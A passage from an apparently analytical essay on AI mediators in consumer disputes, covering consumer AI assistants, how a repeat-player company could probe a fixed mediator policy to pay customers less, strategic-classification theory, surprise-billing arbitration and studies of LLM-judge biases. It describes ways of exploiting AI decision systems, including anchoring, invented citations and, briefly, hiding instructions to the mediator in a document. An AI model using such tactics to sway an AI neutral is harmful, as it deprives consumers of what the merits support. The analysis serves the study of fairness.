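A provider could also bias its software toward companies without meaning to. Suppose it tries two versions of an AI mediator, and both settle 80 per cent of the headphones disputes. Customers receive $90 on average with one version and $80 with the other. Companies that get the $80 version renew their contracts more often, so the provider keeps it. The marketplace saves $400,000 over 50,000 disputes, although it never asked for favourable treatment and nobody instructed the software to help companies. This is an inference about incentives, and there is no evidence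 that a provider has done it. The same pressure would have to influence human neutrals one by one, whereas one change to shared software affects every dispute.

Rossi's account of the AI arbitrator's development suggests whose opinions reach a provider. He had worried about how the association's tens of thousands of customers would react, and the enthusiasm of long-standing customers helped to win him over. Listening to customers is a sensible way to develop a product, but an arbitration provider's long-standing customers are by definition repeat players, and the headphones customer will never be one.

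### What AI assistants do for consumers

The customer can now paste the marketplace's refusal into a chatbot, ask what her rights are and have it draft a reply. This could reduce the company's advantage in skill, which would exist even if the neutral were perfectly fair.

The best evidence that such help works comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards them to the companies. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) studied 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. The share that a detection program identified as very likely AI-written rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8 per cent by the end of the period. Companies gave relief, in money or otherwise, to 49.3 per cent of the people who sent these complaints, compared with 39.9 per cent of people who very likely wrote their own.

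People who use AI may differ from people who don't, so Shin and colleagues also compared postal areas where AI use was more or less likely, based on how many households had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. By this method, using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). The estimate is valid only if internet access and home language affect relief through AI use alone. They did not predict relief before ChatGPT existed, which supports that assumption but can't prove it.

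Shin and colleagues then ran three experiments with 1,010 people, who read complaints and rated from one to seven how likely they would be to offer compensation. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints to make them clearer or more professional without changing the facts. The edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher in the first two experiments and 0.17 higher in the third, where the edited and original texts were equally long. These are small differences in hypothetical decisions, but they suggest that better writing alone helps.

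Some of that benefit could disappear with an AI mediator. Priest's systems responded very little to differences in style between groups, so polished writing may influence software less than it influences a company's complaints staff. Its effect on staff may also shrink as it becomes common. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* (2025) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 17.7 per cent of these complaints by August 2024. Shin and colleagues could not study whether companies were adapting because the public records don't identify the employees who handle complaints.

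Besides improving the prose, a chatbot could remind the headphones customer to ask explicitly for a refund and attach evidence. Richer and better-educated consumers do both more often, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database*.

Evidence from US federal courts is less encouraging. People without lawyers brought 16.8 per cent of non-prisoner civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-run average of about 11 per cent. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the results of these cases had barely changed. Among cases that ended within 180 days, people without lawyers still won outright less than 1 per cent of the time, while settlements rose from about 20 to 23 per cent and dismissals from 60 to 63 per cent. Activity in their cases, measured by entries in the court's records, rose by 38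 per cent, but it also rose by 23 per cent in cases with lawyers, who may be using AI too.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared complaints by people without lawyers that did and didn't show signs of AI drafting. Those with signs of AI drafting cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others, and they won no more often. AI may have helped people file weak claims that they would otherwise have dropped, so the higher dismissal rate doesn't show that it harmed anyone's case.

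The contrast with the financial complaints may come from what happens after the customer writes. A complaints department can grant a refund just to be rid of a problem, whereas a court hears from an opponent and applies legal tests. Mediation falls between the two, because the company responds but the two sides can agree to whatever they like. Neither set of results directly measures how much an assistant would help in mediation.

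Both sides could also leave the bargaining to AI agents. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine language models bargained in pairs over cars, electronics and property. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. When GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator, was the buyer, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, it varied by only 2.6 points across buyers.

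A better agent was therefore worth much more to the seller than to the buyer, at least against that opponent. Newer models have replaced all nine, and haggling over a price isn't the same as claiming a refund. But the marketplace has private information too, since it knows what it usually pays to settle.

How people instruct their agents can matter more than which model they use. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over supply contracts. Switching which of two models in a family was the seller, the stronger or the weaker, shifted the split of the gains by about 17 percentage points. Instructions about how patient to be had the largest effect, accounting for 90 per cent of the explained variation. Changing that instruction costs nothing, but the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. The marketplace could try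 different settings in thousands of disputes, while the customer would have to guess.

### One policy or hundreds of people

Suppose 500 human mediators shared the marketplace's 50,000 disputes equally. The company would have only 100 records for each mediator, and a tactic that worked with one might fail with another. If a single AI mediator with a fixed policy handled every dispute, all the records would be about the same mediator, and what the company learned from one dispute could apply to the others.

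Software also lets a party practise, as the American Arbitration Association's simulator already does for arbitration. If there were a similar tool for mediation, a customer could use it too, but she would spend an evening practising for one $180 claim, while the company could use what it learned thousands of times.

However, companies can also keep track of human neutrals. Brokerages reportedly keep lists of arbitrators to strike. A company doesn't always need to know the individual, because neutrals with the same training often behave alike. In the California lemon-law programmes, arbitrators learned to stay passive, so an experienced representative could expect few questions from any of them.

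A single AI mediator would remove the advantage that brokerages had in choosing arbitrators, but a company could more easily adapt its conduct to the mediator. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

An AI mediator's policy is also more complicated than an arbitrator's general leaning. A brokerage can learn something useful just from the share of a claim that an arbitrator usually awards. An AI mediator responds to the whole conversation, and small changes in wording can alter its reply for no apparent reason. If the provider updates the software, some of the company's 50,000 records would also describe a version no longer in use.

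### A shared memory for consumers

If thousands of customers used the same AI assistant, it could collect the results of their disputes and become something like a repeat player on their side. Suppose 5 per cent of the marketplace's customers used one assistant and half of them reported how their disputes ended. The assistant would have 1,250 records, far fewer than the company's 50,000 but enough to tell the next customer whether $90 is a good offer. Experienced law firms seem to do something similar for the people they represent in arbitration, but few lawyers would take on a single $180 claim.

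The assistant's main difficulty would be finding out how disputes ended. It has the customer's draft, and perhaps the offers she pastes in, but no record of whether she accepted one unless she comes back and says so. The customers who come back may be unusually pleased or angry. A settlement might also forbid the customer to reveal its terms, and the confidentiality that Horton describes in arbitration would hide many other results. The company has no such gaps in its records, because it was a party to every dispute.

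Public records can give consumers only part of the information companies have. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) uses the bureau's public complaints to predict which ones will end in a payment, and a consumer's assistant could do the same. But *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses the same data to help companies spot the complaints likely to cost them money, and companies can add their own private records.

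The public data also have gaps. Shin and colleagues point out that they include only the stories consumers agreed to publish, and don't link one person's complaints over time. The study that Public Citizen summarises found an average payout of $1,470 for successful complaints, but the researchers had access to the bureau's confidential data. All these records concern companies' responses to complaints, so an assistant can't learn from them how a particular mediator behaves.

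Even with complete records, consumers would find it harder to experiment than companies would. The marketplace can try an unusually low first offer in 500 disputes and accept any losses in order to learn what works. A customer has no reason to risk her own refund so that strangers can do better next year. The assistant's provider could test different advice on different customers, but each customer wants the best advice the assistant can give. Without such trials, the assistant could learn only from what customers happened to try.

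## How a company can learn a fixed policy

A company can learn how an AI mediator behaves by probing, which means varying its own conduct across disputes to see how the mediator responds. It might change the size of its first offer, the reason it gives for refusing a refund, or how long it waits before improving the offer. Some of what it learns could help customers too, such as which photographs settle a dispute quickly, but it could also learn how little it can pay.

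### Finding a cut-off in seven disputes

Suppose that every customer claims $400, and that the facts and the law support $320. The company makes one offer in each dispute. The AI mediator urges the customer to accept any offer of at least 65 per cent of her claim, and she always follows its advice. If she rejects the offer, a human hears the dispute and awards her $320, and the hearing costs the company another $40. These numbers are hypothetical.

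The company doesn't know that the cut-off is 65 per cent, but it can find out by halving the range of possible values with each dispute. It first offers 50 per cent. If the customer rejects that, the cut-off must be higher, so the company tries 75 per cent in the next dispute, and so on.

| Dispute | Offer | Share of the claim | Result | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200.00 | 50.0% | rejected | $360.00 |
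| 2 | $300.00 | 75.0% | accepted | $300.00 |
| 3 | $250.00 | 62.5% | rejected | $360.00 |
| 4 | $275.00 | 68.8% | accepted | $275.00 |
| 5 | $262.50 | 65.6% | accepted | $262.50 |
| 6 | $256.25 | 64.1% | rejected | $360.00 |
| 7 | $259.38 | 64.8% | rejected | $360.00 |

After seven disputes, the company knows that the cut-off is between 64.8 and 65.6 per cent. It might guess that the designer chose a round 65 per cent and offer exactly $260 in the eighth dispute, which the customer accepts. From then on it pays $260 for claims worth $320. It saves $60 a dispute, or about $3 million over 50,000 disputes.

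The company spent $2,277.50 on the first seven disputes during its search, only $37.50 more than if it had offered all seven customers $320 and they had accepted.

A policy's exploitability is the most a party can gain by adapting to it instead of acting in good faith. If good faith here means offering $320, the exploitability is $60 a dispute, all of it due to the gap between the mediator's cut-off and what the claim merits. If the mediator endorsed only offers of 80 per cent or more, the company could find the cut-off just as quickly but would gain nothing from knowing it.

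Not every customer has to follow the mediator's advice for this to work. If only 70 per cent did and the rest went to the human, a $260 offer would cost the company $290 on average, saving it $30 a dispute. The company saves money as long as more than 40 per cent of customers follow the advice.

### When the mediator's replies vary

A language model may respond differently each time it sees the same offer, so a company learns little from one rejection. Suppose the mediator endorses a $260 offer half the time, and the company wants to know whether explaining the offer differently would raise this to 60 per cent. It could use one explanation in some disputes and the other in the rest, then compare the endorsement rates.

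The number of disputes it needs for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.6, this gives about 385 disputes for each version. The 1.96 limits to 5 per cent the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives the company an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size. Testing both versions takes 770 disputes, or 1.5 per cent of the company's 50,000.

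An endorsed offer costs the company $260 and a rejected one costs $360, so raising the endorsement rate by ten percentage points saves an average of $10 per dispute. The company would save more than $490,000 over the disputes that remain after the test. If the new explanation instead lowered the endorsement rate by ten points, the company would lose about $3,850 on the disputes used to test it.

The company would struggle to detect much smaller effects. Telling 50 per cent from 51 per cent would take about 39,000 disputes for each version, more than it has in total. But such a small effect would be worth only $1 a dispute, and a company that doesn't need statistical proof can use whichever version has done better so far.

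Variation in the replies therefore makes the size of the company matter more. A landlord with 20 similar disputes could finish the search and profit from it if the cut-off were sharp. If the replies were noisy, the landlord would never have enough cases to tell the two explanations apart, but the marketplace would do so within 2 per cent of its caseload. A large group of human mediators is harder to learn for the same reason. With a hundred records for each of 500 mediators, the company would have too few to test any one of them this way, although it could still learn what works on average. A mediator could also vary its cut-off deliberately, which would slow the company's search.

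### Why the customer can't do the same

The company spent $37.50 on its search, which is less than a tenth of a cent for each of its 50,000 disputes. A customer has no later disputes to spread such an expense over, and she sees only one offer and one recommendation. If the mediator recommends that she accept $260, she can infer that its cut-off is no higher than 65 per cent, but it might be 30 per cent. To find out, she would need to see how the mediator responds to other offers, but the company decides what to offer.

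The company can also find the cut-off much faster if it chooses the offers. If it only looked back at past offers, spread at random between zero and the full claim, it would need about 200 of them to narrow the cut-off to one percentage point on average. It needs only seven if it chooses each offer based on the last reply.

A consumer's AI assistant may learn little from 1,250 reports of past disputes once the company has settled on offering $260, because nearly every report will describe an offer of $260 that the mediator endorsed. The assistant will also stop seeing awards of $320, because disputes no longer reach the human who would make them. The company's conduct therefore determines how much its customers can learn from one another. They could still compare disputes from before the company settled on its offer, if anyone had kept records of them.

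### The theory of adapting to a rule

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification. A bank or a school uses a rule to accept or reject people, and people change what they submit to pass. The basic model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). A designer publishes a rule *f*. An applicant with features *x* can change them to *y* at a cost of *c*(*x*, *y*). She gains 1 if the rule accepts her and loses 1 if it rejects her, so she will change her features if that turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. The designer wants to classify her correctly by her original features, and chooses the rule knowing that she will respond this way.

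One of their examples is a school that predicts a child's success from the number of books at home. Parents who know this can buy books and never read them. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and every family would buy up to 40 more to get in. The school can require 140. A family with 101 books will buy 39 and pass, while a family with 80 would need 60 more and won't buy them. The rule makes the right decisions, but deserving families with fewer than 140 books have to waste money on more.

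Hardt and colleagues proved that a designer can get as close as it likes to the best achievable accuracy when costs are separable, as they are here, meaning that each state has its own cost. Their proof assumes that the designer knows the costs and that applicants know the rule. For costs in general, even finding an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) points out that this approach fails when groups face different costs. If poorer families can afford only ten extra books, a bar of 140 excludes a poor family with 120, which can reach only 130. Lowering the bar to 110 lets in a rich family that has 75 and buys 35 more. A mediator that applies one policy to both sides may have a similar problem, because a company can rewrite its standard refusal once and use it in many disputes, whereas each customer has to write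 her own message.

Keeping the rule secret is an obvious defence, but Hardt and colleagues doubted that it would last, since outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when people try. In their model, each applicant sees a sample of other people's applications and results, estimates the hidden rule from it and responds to the estimate. The designer guards against gaming but assumes, wrongly, that everyone knows the real rule. The price of opacity is the extra error that results:

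*price of opacity* = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

Here *f̂* is the applicants' estimate of *f*, and err(*f*, *f̂*) is the share of wrong decisions when the designer uses *f* and applicants respond to *f̂*.

Small mistakes in estimating the boundary can have large effects, because people who change their applications do only as much as they think they need to. Many of them end up right beside the estimated boundary, and they all fail if the real one is slightly further away. Ghalme and colleagues proved that secrecy increases errors (a positive "price of opacity") whenever enough people are in this position, although it reduces errors in some other cases.

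They also simulated applicants using 20,222 loan records from the lending website Prosper. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw only a few other results, and by about 4 points even when they saw 4,096. Among deserving applicants who would have passed if they had known the rule, roughly half failed when they had little information. One simulated applicant would have got her loan with her original application, but she changed it because nearly all her contacts had been refused, and she was then refused too.

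These users are more like the headphones customer than the marketplace. They take whatever examples their contacts provide, and they apply once. If these results carried over to mediation, a secret policy would mainly hurt customers, while the company could discover it by probing. Publishing the policy would then help customers more than the company, though it would also spare smaller companies the search.

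What people can learn depends on how much their examples vary as well as on how many they have. In Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, two groups estimate a hidden scoring rule from the records of their own members. The score is a weighted sum of an applicant's features, with weights *w*. Each group *g* recovers only

*w*_est(*g*) = Π_*g* *w*

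where Π_*g* keeps the part of the rule that concerns features on which the group's members differ. If no customer in a group ever attaches a photograph, the group's records can't show whether photographs help. A company that probes doesn't have this limitation, because it can create whatever variation it needs.

Bechavod and colleagues modelled genuine improvement, such as a borrower becoming better able to repay, with no gaming. The designer in their model wants as much improvement as possible across both groups. They showed that because the groups have unequal information, even the best rule for this purpose can leave one group worse off than before. Both groups are certain to improve under some conditions, for example if effort is about equally hard for them.

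Later work suggests that more information does not always give a party an advantage. In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025), people receive a noisy signal of the rule. When they take the signal at face value, the gap between groups can grow without limit as the noise increases, and the group that can adapt more easily sometimes suffers most. The gap stays bounded if people combine the signal with sensible prior beliefs. A company that reads too much into a lucky run of settlements could likewise adopt a bad strategy. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), a designer can sometimes improve accuracy by revealing part of the rule, if this helps qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same. That result assumes everyone starts with the same beliefs about the rule, which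 would not be true of the marketplace and its customers.

In all of this work, people get their information from the designer or from other people's results, whereas the company in the $400 example generates its own by choosing what to try. The theory supports the claims that secrecy is a weak defence and that unequal information can hurt the less informed side, but it doesn't show how fast a repeat player would learn a real mediator's policy.

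### Practising outside real disputes

Every probe in the $400 example is a real dispute, and each rejected offer costs the company $40 more than paying $320 at the start. If the company could run the mediator on invented cases, it would avoid this cost. It could also change one sentence in a case and keep everything else the same, whereas two real disputes always differ in other ways.

In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association announced a tool of this kind for arbitration, the Resolution Simulator. It uses the same reasoning and analysis as the association's AI arbitrator. According to the association's *Resolution Simulator Powered by the AI Arbitrator* (2026), one party uploads the arguments and evidence for both sides, checks the software's list of issues, and receives an analysis followed by a non-binding simulated decision.

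The tool has a legitimate purpose. A builder who sees that its case is weak may settle before both sides spend money on a hearing, and a lawyer can use the result to persuade an overconfident client that the case is weaker than they think. The law firm Dechert also suggests that practitioners consider using a simulator to test the AI arbitrator's capabilities, so at least some lawyers see it as a way to learn about the software as well as the case.

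A party could also submit several versions of the same case to see which gets the best result. The product page for the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* mentions no limit on repeated runs, but it doesn't suggest them. The lessons would have limited value because no human takes part in the simulation, whereas a human arbitrator can change the draft award in a real case. Before filing, the party also has to guess what its opponent will say. The page, which gives an August launch date, restricts the tool to documents-only commercial and construction disputes, so the headphones marketplace couldn't use it to prepare for consumer cases.

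Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* also warns that the simulator may reinforce the account of the party that supplies the materials, and that a party with more resources could use a favourable simulated decision to pressure its opponent into a poor settlement. The article contrasts the simulator with a service from the SCC, an arbitration institution, in which both parties must agree to take part and a named human expert gives a non-binding assessment within 21 days.

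A company might not need an official simulator to practice with an AI mediator. Anyone with the commercial language models and instructions that Hale and Gratch's mediator uses could run thousands of practice mediations with invented customers. A company without the instructions could write its own imitation of the mediator and adjust the imitation to match its records of real disputes, but how well this would work is unknown.

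### How doctors and insurers adapted to arbitration

US healthcare provides a large public record of how high-volume parties behave in a process with fixed rules. The No Surprises Act, which Congress passed in 2020, protects patients from unexpectedly large bills when a doctor outside their insurer's network treats them. If the doctor's side and the insurer can't agree on a price, each submits an offer and a private arbitrator must choose one of the two. The arbitrator must consider several factors, including a benchmark that is roughly the insurer's median in-network price for the same service.

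The patient takes no part in this process. Both sides usually have many disputes, so the record can't show how parties who rarely have disputes fare. The neutrals are also arbitration firms and non-profits rather than AI mediators. The record may still show whether parties change their conduct as results accumulate.

*Arbitration and Negotiated Prices* (Chartock and Whaley, 2025) reports that officials expected about 20,000 federal independent dispute resolution cases a year. Parties started 1,372,563 in the second half of 2025 alone, according to the *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the online portal. The ten most active parties or representatives started 66 per cent of these cases, and the top three started 38 per cent. Doctors, hospitals and air ambulance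 companies won about 85 per cent of the decisions.

Choosing between two final offers gives away a lot about the arbitrator. In Chartock and Whaley's basic model, the arbitrator has a preferred price *w*ₐ and picks whichever offer is closer. The provider wins if

*w*ₐ > (*w*ᵢ + *w*ₚ) / 2

where *w*ᵢ is the insurer's offer and *w*ₚ is the provider's. In their illustration, the insurer offers $100 in two similar cases, and the provider wins with an offer of $120 but loses with $121. The arbitrator's preferred price must therefore be between $110 and $110.50. Chartock and Whaley use this logic to estimate arbitrators' preferences from a long series of offers and results. A provider group with thousands of cases could do the same, much as the company in the $400 example finds the mediator's cut-off.

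The model predicts that each side would win half the time if both knew the arbitrators equally well and were equally careful. Providers won 84 per cent of the cases in Chartock and Whaley's data, so something in the basic model is wrong.

Winning offers have also risen. In surgery, the median winning offer was about 3 times the benchmark in early 2023, over 9 times a year later and about 13 times by the end of 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* (2025). In neurology, it rose from just over 3 times to nearly 17 times. The Niskanen Center's *New data shows No Surprises Act arbitration is growing healthcare waste* attributes the general rise largely to providers, who asked for more and kept winning, while insurers' offers stayed close to the benchmark. The centre, which criticises the system,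 also reports in *New data same problem No Surprises Act arbitration abuse persists* that CMS told the Wall Street Journal "the system is being gamed".

Learning could produce this pattern. Suppose an arbitrator thinks 3 times the benchmark is fair and the insurer always offers the benchmark. The provider can win with any offer below 5 times the benchmark, because its offer is closer than the insurer's to what the arbitrator thinks is fair. A provider that began by asking for 3 times the benchmark would keep winning as it asked for more, and would have no reason to stop raising its offers until it started to lose.

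That can't easily explain the whole rise. By the same rule, an offer of 13 times the benchmark beats an offer equal to the benchmark only if the arbitrator thinks a fair price is at least 7 times the benchmark. It seems unlikely that arbitrators had always thought this and surgeons merely discovered it. The mix of operations and doctors may have changed, or the arbitrators may have. Chartock and Whaley favour an explanation based on fees. Arbitrators earn money for each case, and providers start nearly all of them (insurers started only 131 of almost 1.2 million in the first half of 2025, according to Axios), so arbitrators have a reason to keep providers coming back.

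The win rate is no better as evidence. It rose from 70 per cent at the start of 2023 to 87 per cent at the end, according to Georgetown CHIR's *Independent Dispute Resolution Process 2024 Data*. But the Congressional Research Service found that providers did better in 2024 than in 2023 largely because more insurers failed to submit an offer or pay their fees, and so lost by default. In *No Surprises Act Independent Dispute Resolution*, Klapper, Dardano and colleagues (2026) question whether statistics like these can support claims of abuse, and ask, among other things, whether the cases that reach arbitration are typical. The question is fair, even though several of them work for medical practices, which have an interest in the answer.

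There is better evidence that parties learned the procedure. Arbitrators found 69 per cent of disputes ineligible in the system's first months, but only 19 per cent by the second half of 2025. CMS thinks the parties' growing familiarity with the rules probably contributed, along with improvements to the process, such as forms that catch duplicate cases. This kind of learning saves everyone time, and it doesn't show that anyone moved prices away from what the merits supported.

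The insurers' behaviour is harder to explain, because they are repeat players too. UnitedHealthcare took part in about 30 per cent of disputes over emergency and similar care in 2024. Yet insurers as a group offered the benchmark or less in nearly half of the disputes that year, and they kept losing. They may have made low offers to avoid paying more in later disputes. CMS notes that providers often base their offers on what the same insurer has paid before, so a generous offer in one dispute could raise what the insurer has to pay in the next. If so, a party can have good reasons not to adapt to the arbitrator, even when it has thousands of results to learn from.

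Some insurers also did little to influence who decided their cases. In *No Surprises Act arbitrators vary in provider win rates and payments*, Valtadoros (2026) obtained records of how the parties chose among 13 arbitration organisations for cases filed in 2023. Providers won 45 per cent of decisions at one organisation and 93 per cent at another, although the organisations may have received different kinds of case. A party that does not answer its opponent's proposal accepts the proposed arbitrator by default. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Tennessee left the proposal unanswered in 90 per cent of its 20,456 cases, whereas UnitedHealthcare left 4 per cent unanswered. TeamHealth, the provider with the most cases, almost never let an insurer choose by default. Valtadoros can't tell whether the passive insurers were careless, content with the proposal or unaware of the differences, but a large caseload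 clearly doesn't guarantee that a company will act on what it could learn.

A researcher could test for learning more directly by tracking one provider group's offers for the same procedure in disputes with the same insurer, and checking whether the offers rise after wins and fall after losses. The public files contain offers and results, and since the second half of 2025 they have also included the arbitrator's name.

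### Direct evidence about AI mediators

The evidence on AI mediators is still indirect. Neither Hale and Gratch's mediation experiment nor Priest's test of reworded complaints examined whether a party could learn to predict an AI system's responses. Wolters Kluwer discusses strategic misuse of the simulator as a risk but reports no cases of it.

The claim that a company could learn a real mediator's policy is therefore an inference. It is fairly safe if the policy contains a simple rule, such as endorsing any offer above a certain percentage. It is less safe if the mediator weighs a whole conversation, because the company would first have to guess which of the many things it could change are worth testing.

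Outsiders might not notice if a company succeeded. In the $400 example, every dispute after the search ends in a quick settlement that the customer accepted on a neutral mediator's advice. She is unlikely to complain, because she can't know that she would have received another $60 at a hearing.

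## When learning the mediator becomes gaming

Learning which photographs settle a dispute quickly doesn't harm customers, but the company in the $400 example used what it learned to pay each customer $60 less than the merits supported. A useful definition of gaming has to cover the second case but not the first.

One possible test is that conduct counts as gaming when it moves the outcome away from the merits and works only because of how the mediator responds. Good preparation isn't gaming under this test, because evidence that helps a mediator see what happened moves the outcome towards the merits. The test also excludes pressure and deceit that would work just as well if the company dealt with the customer directly.

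### How strategic classification draws the line

In the school example from strategic classification, parents bought books that nobody read. Other parents might respond to the same rule by reading with their children, which is what the school wanted. Much of the early work in the field treated both responses as gaming.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, objected that some effort is self-improvement. In their model, a person divides effort among several actions, the actions raise features that an evaluator can see, and the evaluator chooses how to score those features. Effort is gaming if it isn't the kind the evaluator wants to promote. This definition would suit mediation poorly because the software's provider, as the evaluator, would decide what counts as gaming, and it may want quick settlements and depends on companies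 for business. If the provider was content with every $260 settlement, the company in the $400 example wouldn't be gaming by this definition.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, classed a change as improvement if it affects the quality the evaluator cares about, and as gaming if it affects only the signs of that quality. An employer who rewards punctuality, for example, needs to know whether arriving on time makes people more productive. Miller and colleagues proved that successfully rewarding improvement requires solving a causal problem of this kind.

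Their distinction would label too much as gaming if applied directly to disputes. The merits depend on past events, such as whether the headphones worked when they arrived. The marketplace can't change the merits once the dispute has begun, so even submitting a truthful photograph would count as gaming. For evidence and arguments, it makes more sense to ask whether they bring the outcome closer to what the merits support.

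### Five hard cases

Suppose an insurer learns that complete records help it win disputes, and starts keeping them. If the records are accurate and the insurer hands over all of them, they will sometimes prove the customer right, and outcomes will better reflect the merits of each case. This is good preparation, even if the insurer only wanted to win. It becomes gaming if the insurer submits only the records that help its case and the mediator treats them as the complete file.

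Companies may be most tempted to game the mediator in close cases. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people near a cut-off choose manipulation over improvement because it takes less effort, even though it may fail and improvement is certain to work. An insurer whose file is missing only one note of a phone call might likewise write the note afterwards.

Suppose a landlord learns that the mediator accepts any itemized cleaning bill. The cleaning cost $120, but the landlord submits a bill with seven items that add up to $260. One tenant would have refused to pay, but gives in when the mediator calls the bill reasonable. Another would have paid without questioning the bill, so the landlord could have cheated her without the mediator. Only the first case is gaming, but both may be fraud, so whether conduct counts as gaming doesn't tell us how serious it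 is.

The platform that apologises early is harder to place. An apology is usually a good thing, and some customers would rather have one than a few extra dollars. Suppose that customers who bargain directly with the platform settle for $12 less on average after an apology, but that the refund falls by $20 when a mediator suggests it. Let *p*(*c*, *π*) be the average payment when the company behaves in way *c* towards a mediator with policy *π*. Let *c*₀ be good-faith conduct, and let ∅ mean that there is no mediator. The part of the company's gain that comes from the mediator is

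[*p*(*c*₀, *π*) − *p*(*c*, *π*)] − [*p*(*c*₀, ∅) − *p*(*c*, ∅)]

or $20 − $12 = $8 in this case. The customers would have given up the other $12 anyway.

Defining gaming as conduct that works only through the mediator is too strict, because few tactics affect the mediator without also affecting the customer. A better definition is that conduct is gaming to the extent that it moves the outcome away from the merits by influencing the mediator.

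This helps with the company that opens low because the mediator proposes midpoints. Low opening offers are lawful and common, but this one is gaming. Each dollar off the company's offer takes 50 cents off the proposal. If the customer claims the $180 she paid and the merits support all of it, an opening offer of $90 leads to a proposal of $135, and an offer of $20 leads to $100. She can't make up the difference by claiming more than she paid.

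But if the merits supported only $100, the same $20 offer would bring the midpoint to exactly that amount. An offer can be gaming in one dispute and harmless in another, so the definition is better suited to studying the results of many disputes than to setting rules for what a company may do in a single dispute.

In the last case, a company misstates its priorities to a mediator that trades concessions. Suppose each side privately divides 100 points between the $180 refund and an apology. The mediator proposes the deal that gives both sides the same score and makes that score as high as possible. The customer puts 60 points on the refund and 40 on the apology. The marketplace cares mainly about money, so its honest answer would be 95 points for keeping the $180 and 5 for not apologising.

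| Points the marketplace claims for not apologising | Mediator's proposal |
|---|---|
| 5 (honest) | apology and $64 |
| 30 | apology and $42 |
| 50 | no apology and $164 |

A moderate lie by the company makes the apology look like a bigger concession, so the customer gets less money with it. A bigger lie backfires, because the best equal deal no longer includes an apology. A company with many disputes could learn by trial and error how big a lie to tell. If the merits support a full refund, this is clearly gaming. But even the honest answer leaves the customer far short of that refund, because this mediator ignores the merits.

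Gaming also implies that the company knows how the mediator responds. A platform whose staff apologise out of politeness may lower the amounts the mediator suggests as much as one that tested apologies on hundreds of customers, but only the second is using what it has learned. Hiding instructions to the mediator in a document would be gaming under any sensible definition.

### Evidence on opening offers

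Few researchers have tested these tactics on an AI mediator. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which language models negotiate with each other or act as judges, usually by choosing the better of two answers to a question.

Anchoring is the influence of an early number on a later one. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), AI agents bargained over a camera that the seller first priced at either $550 or $520, and the higher opening price generally led to a higher final price. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that anchoring persisted in the leading models of the time, whether their randomness was set to zero or to a high level.

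Those models were bargaining for one side, which a mediator doesn't do. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) is closer to mediation in one respect, because the model had no stake in the result. The researchers showed AI judges earlier scores, some of them chosen at random, and concluded that such scores compromise the judges' independence. But a company's offer isn't random, and a mediator has good reason to consider it. Nobody has measured how much an unreasonable offer moves the mediator's proposal. Telling the model to ignore the number may not be enough, since *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) notes that earlier experiments found limits to fixes of this kind.

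### Evidence on length, tone and confidence

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested how irrelevant changes to a text affect AI judges. Each model chose the better of two answers. The researchers then changed how one answer looked or added a comment, and counted the verdicts that changed. They subtracted the verdict changes that occurred when a model received the same prompt twice.

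| Change | Verdicts changed per 100, five models from 2026 | Verdicts changed per 100, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone in either answer | 29–38 | 17 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 26–35 | 7 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 9–32 | 13 |
| Padding in the better answer | 10–19 | 7 |
| Padding in the worse answer | 0–3 | 16 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 1–6 | 15 |
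| Answers in reverse order | 1–6 | 37 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, whereas the 2026 models penalized them. The effect of length also varies between model families. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama and two other models favored longer answers, Claude favored shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A company therefore can't assume that long letters help and has to test the mediator it faces.

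Tone had the largest effect in most of the 2026 models, but it would probably matter less in a dispute. Both answers in this test were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An angry or tearful rewrite can easily make an answer less clear, so the judges may have been responding to the loss of clarity. In Priest's test with consumer complaints, where the facts could decide the result, differences in style between groups hardly changed who received money.

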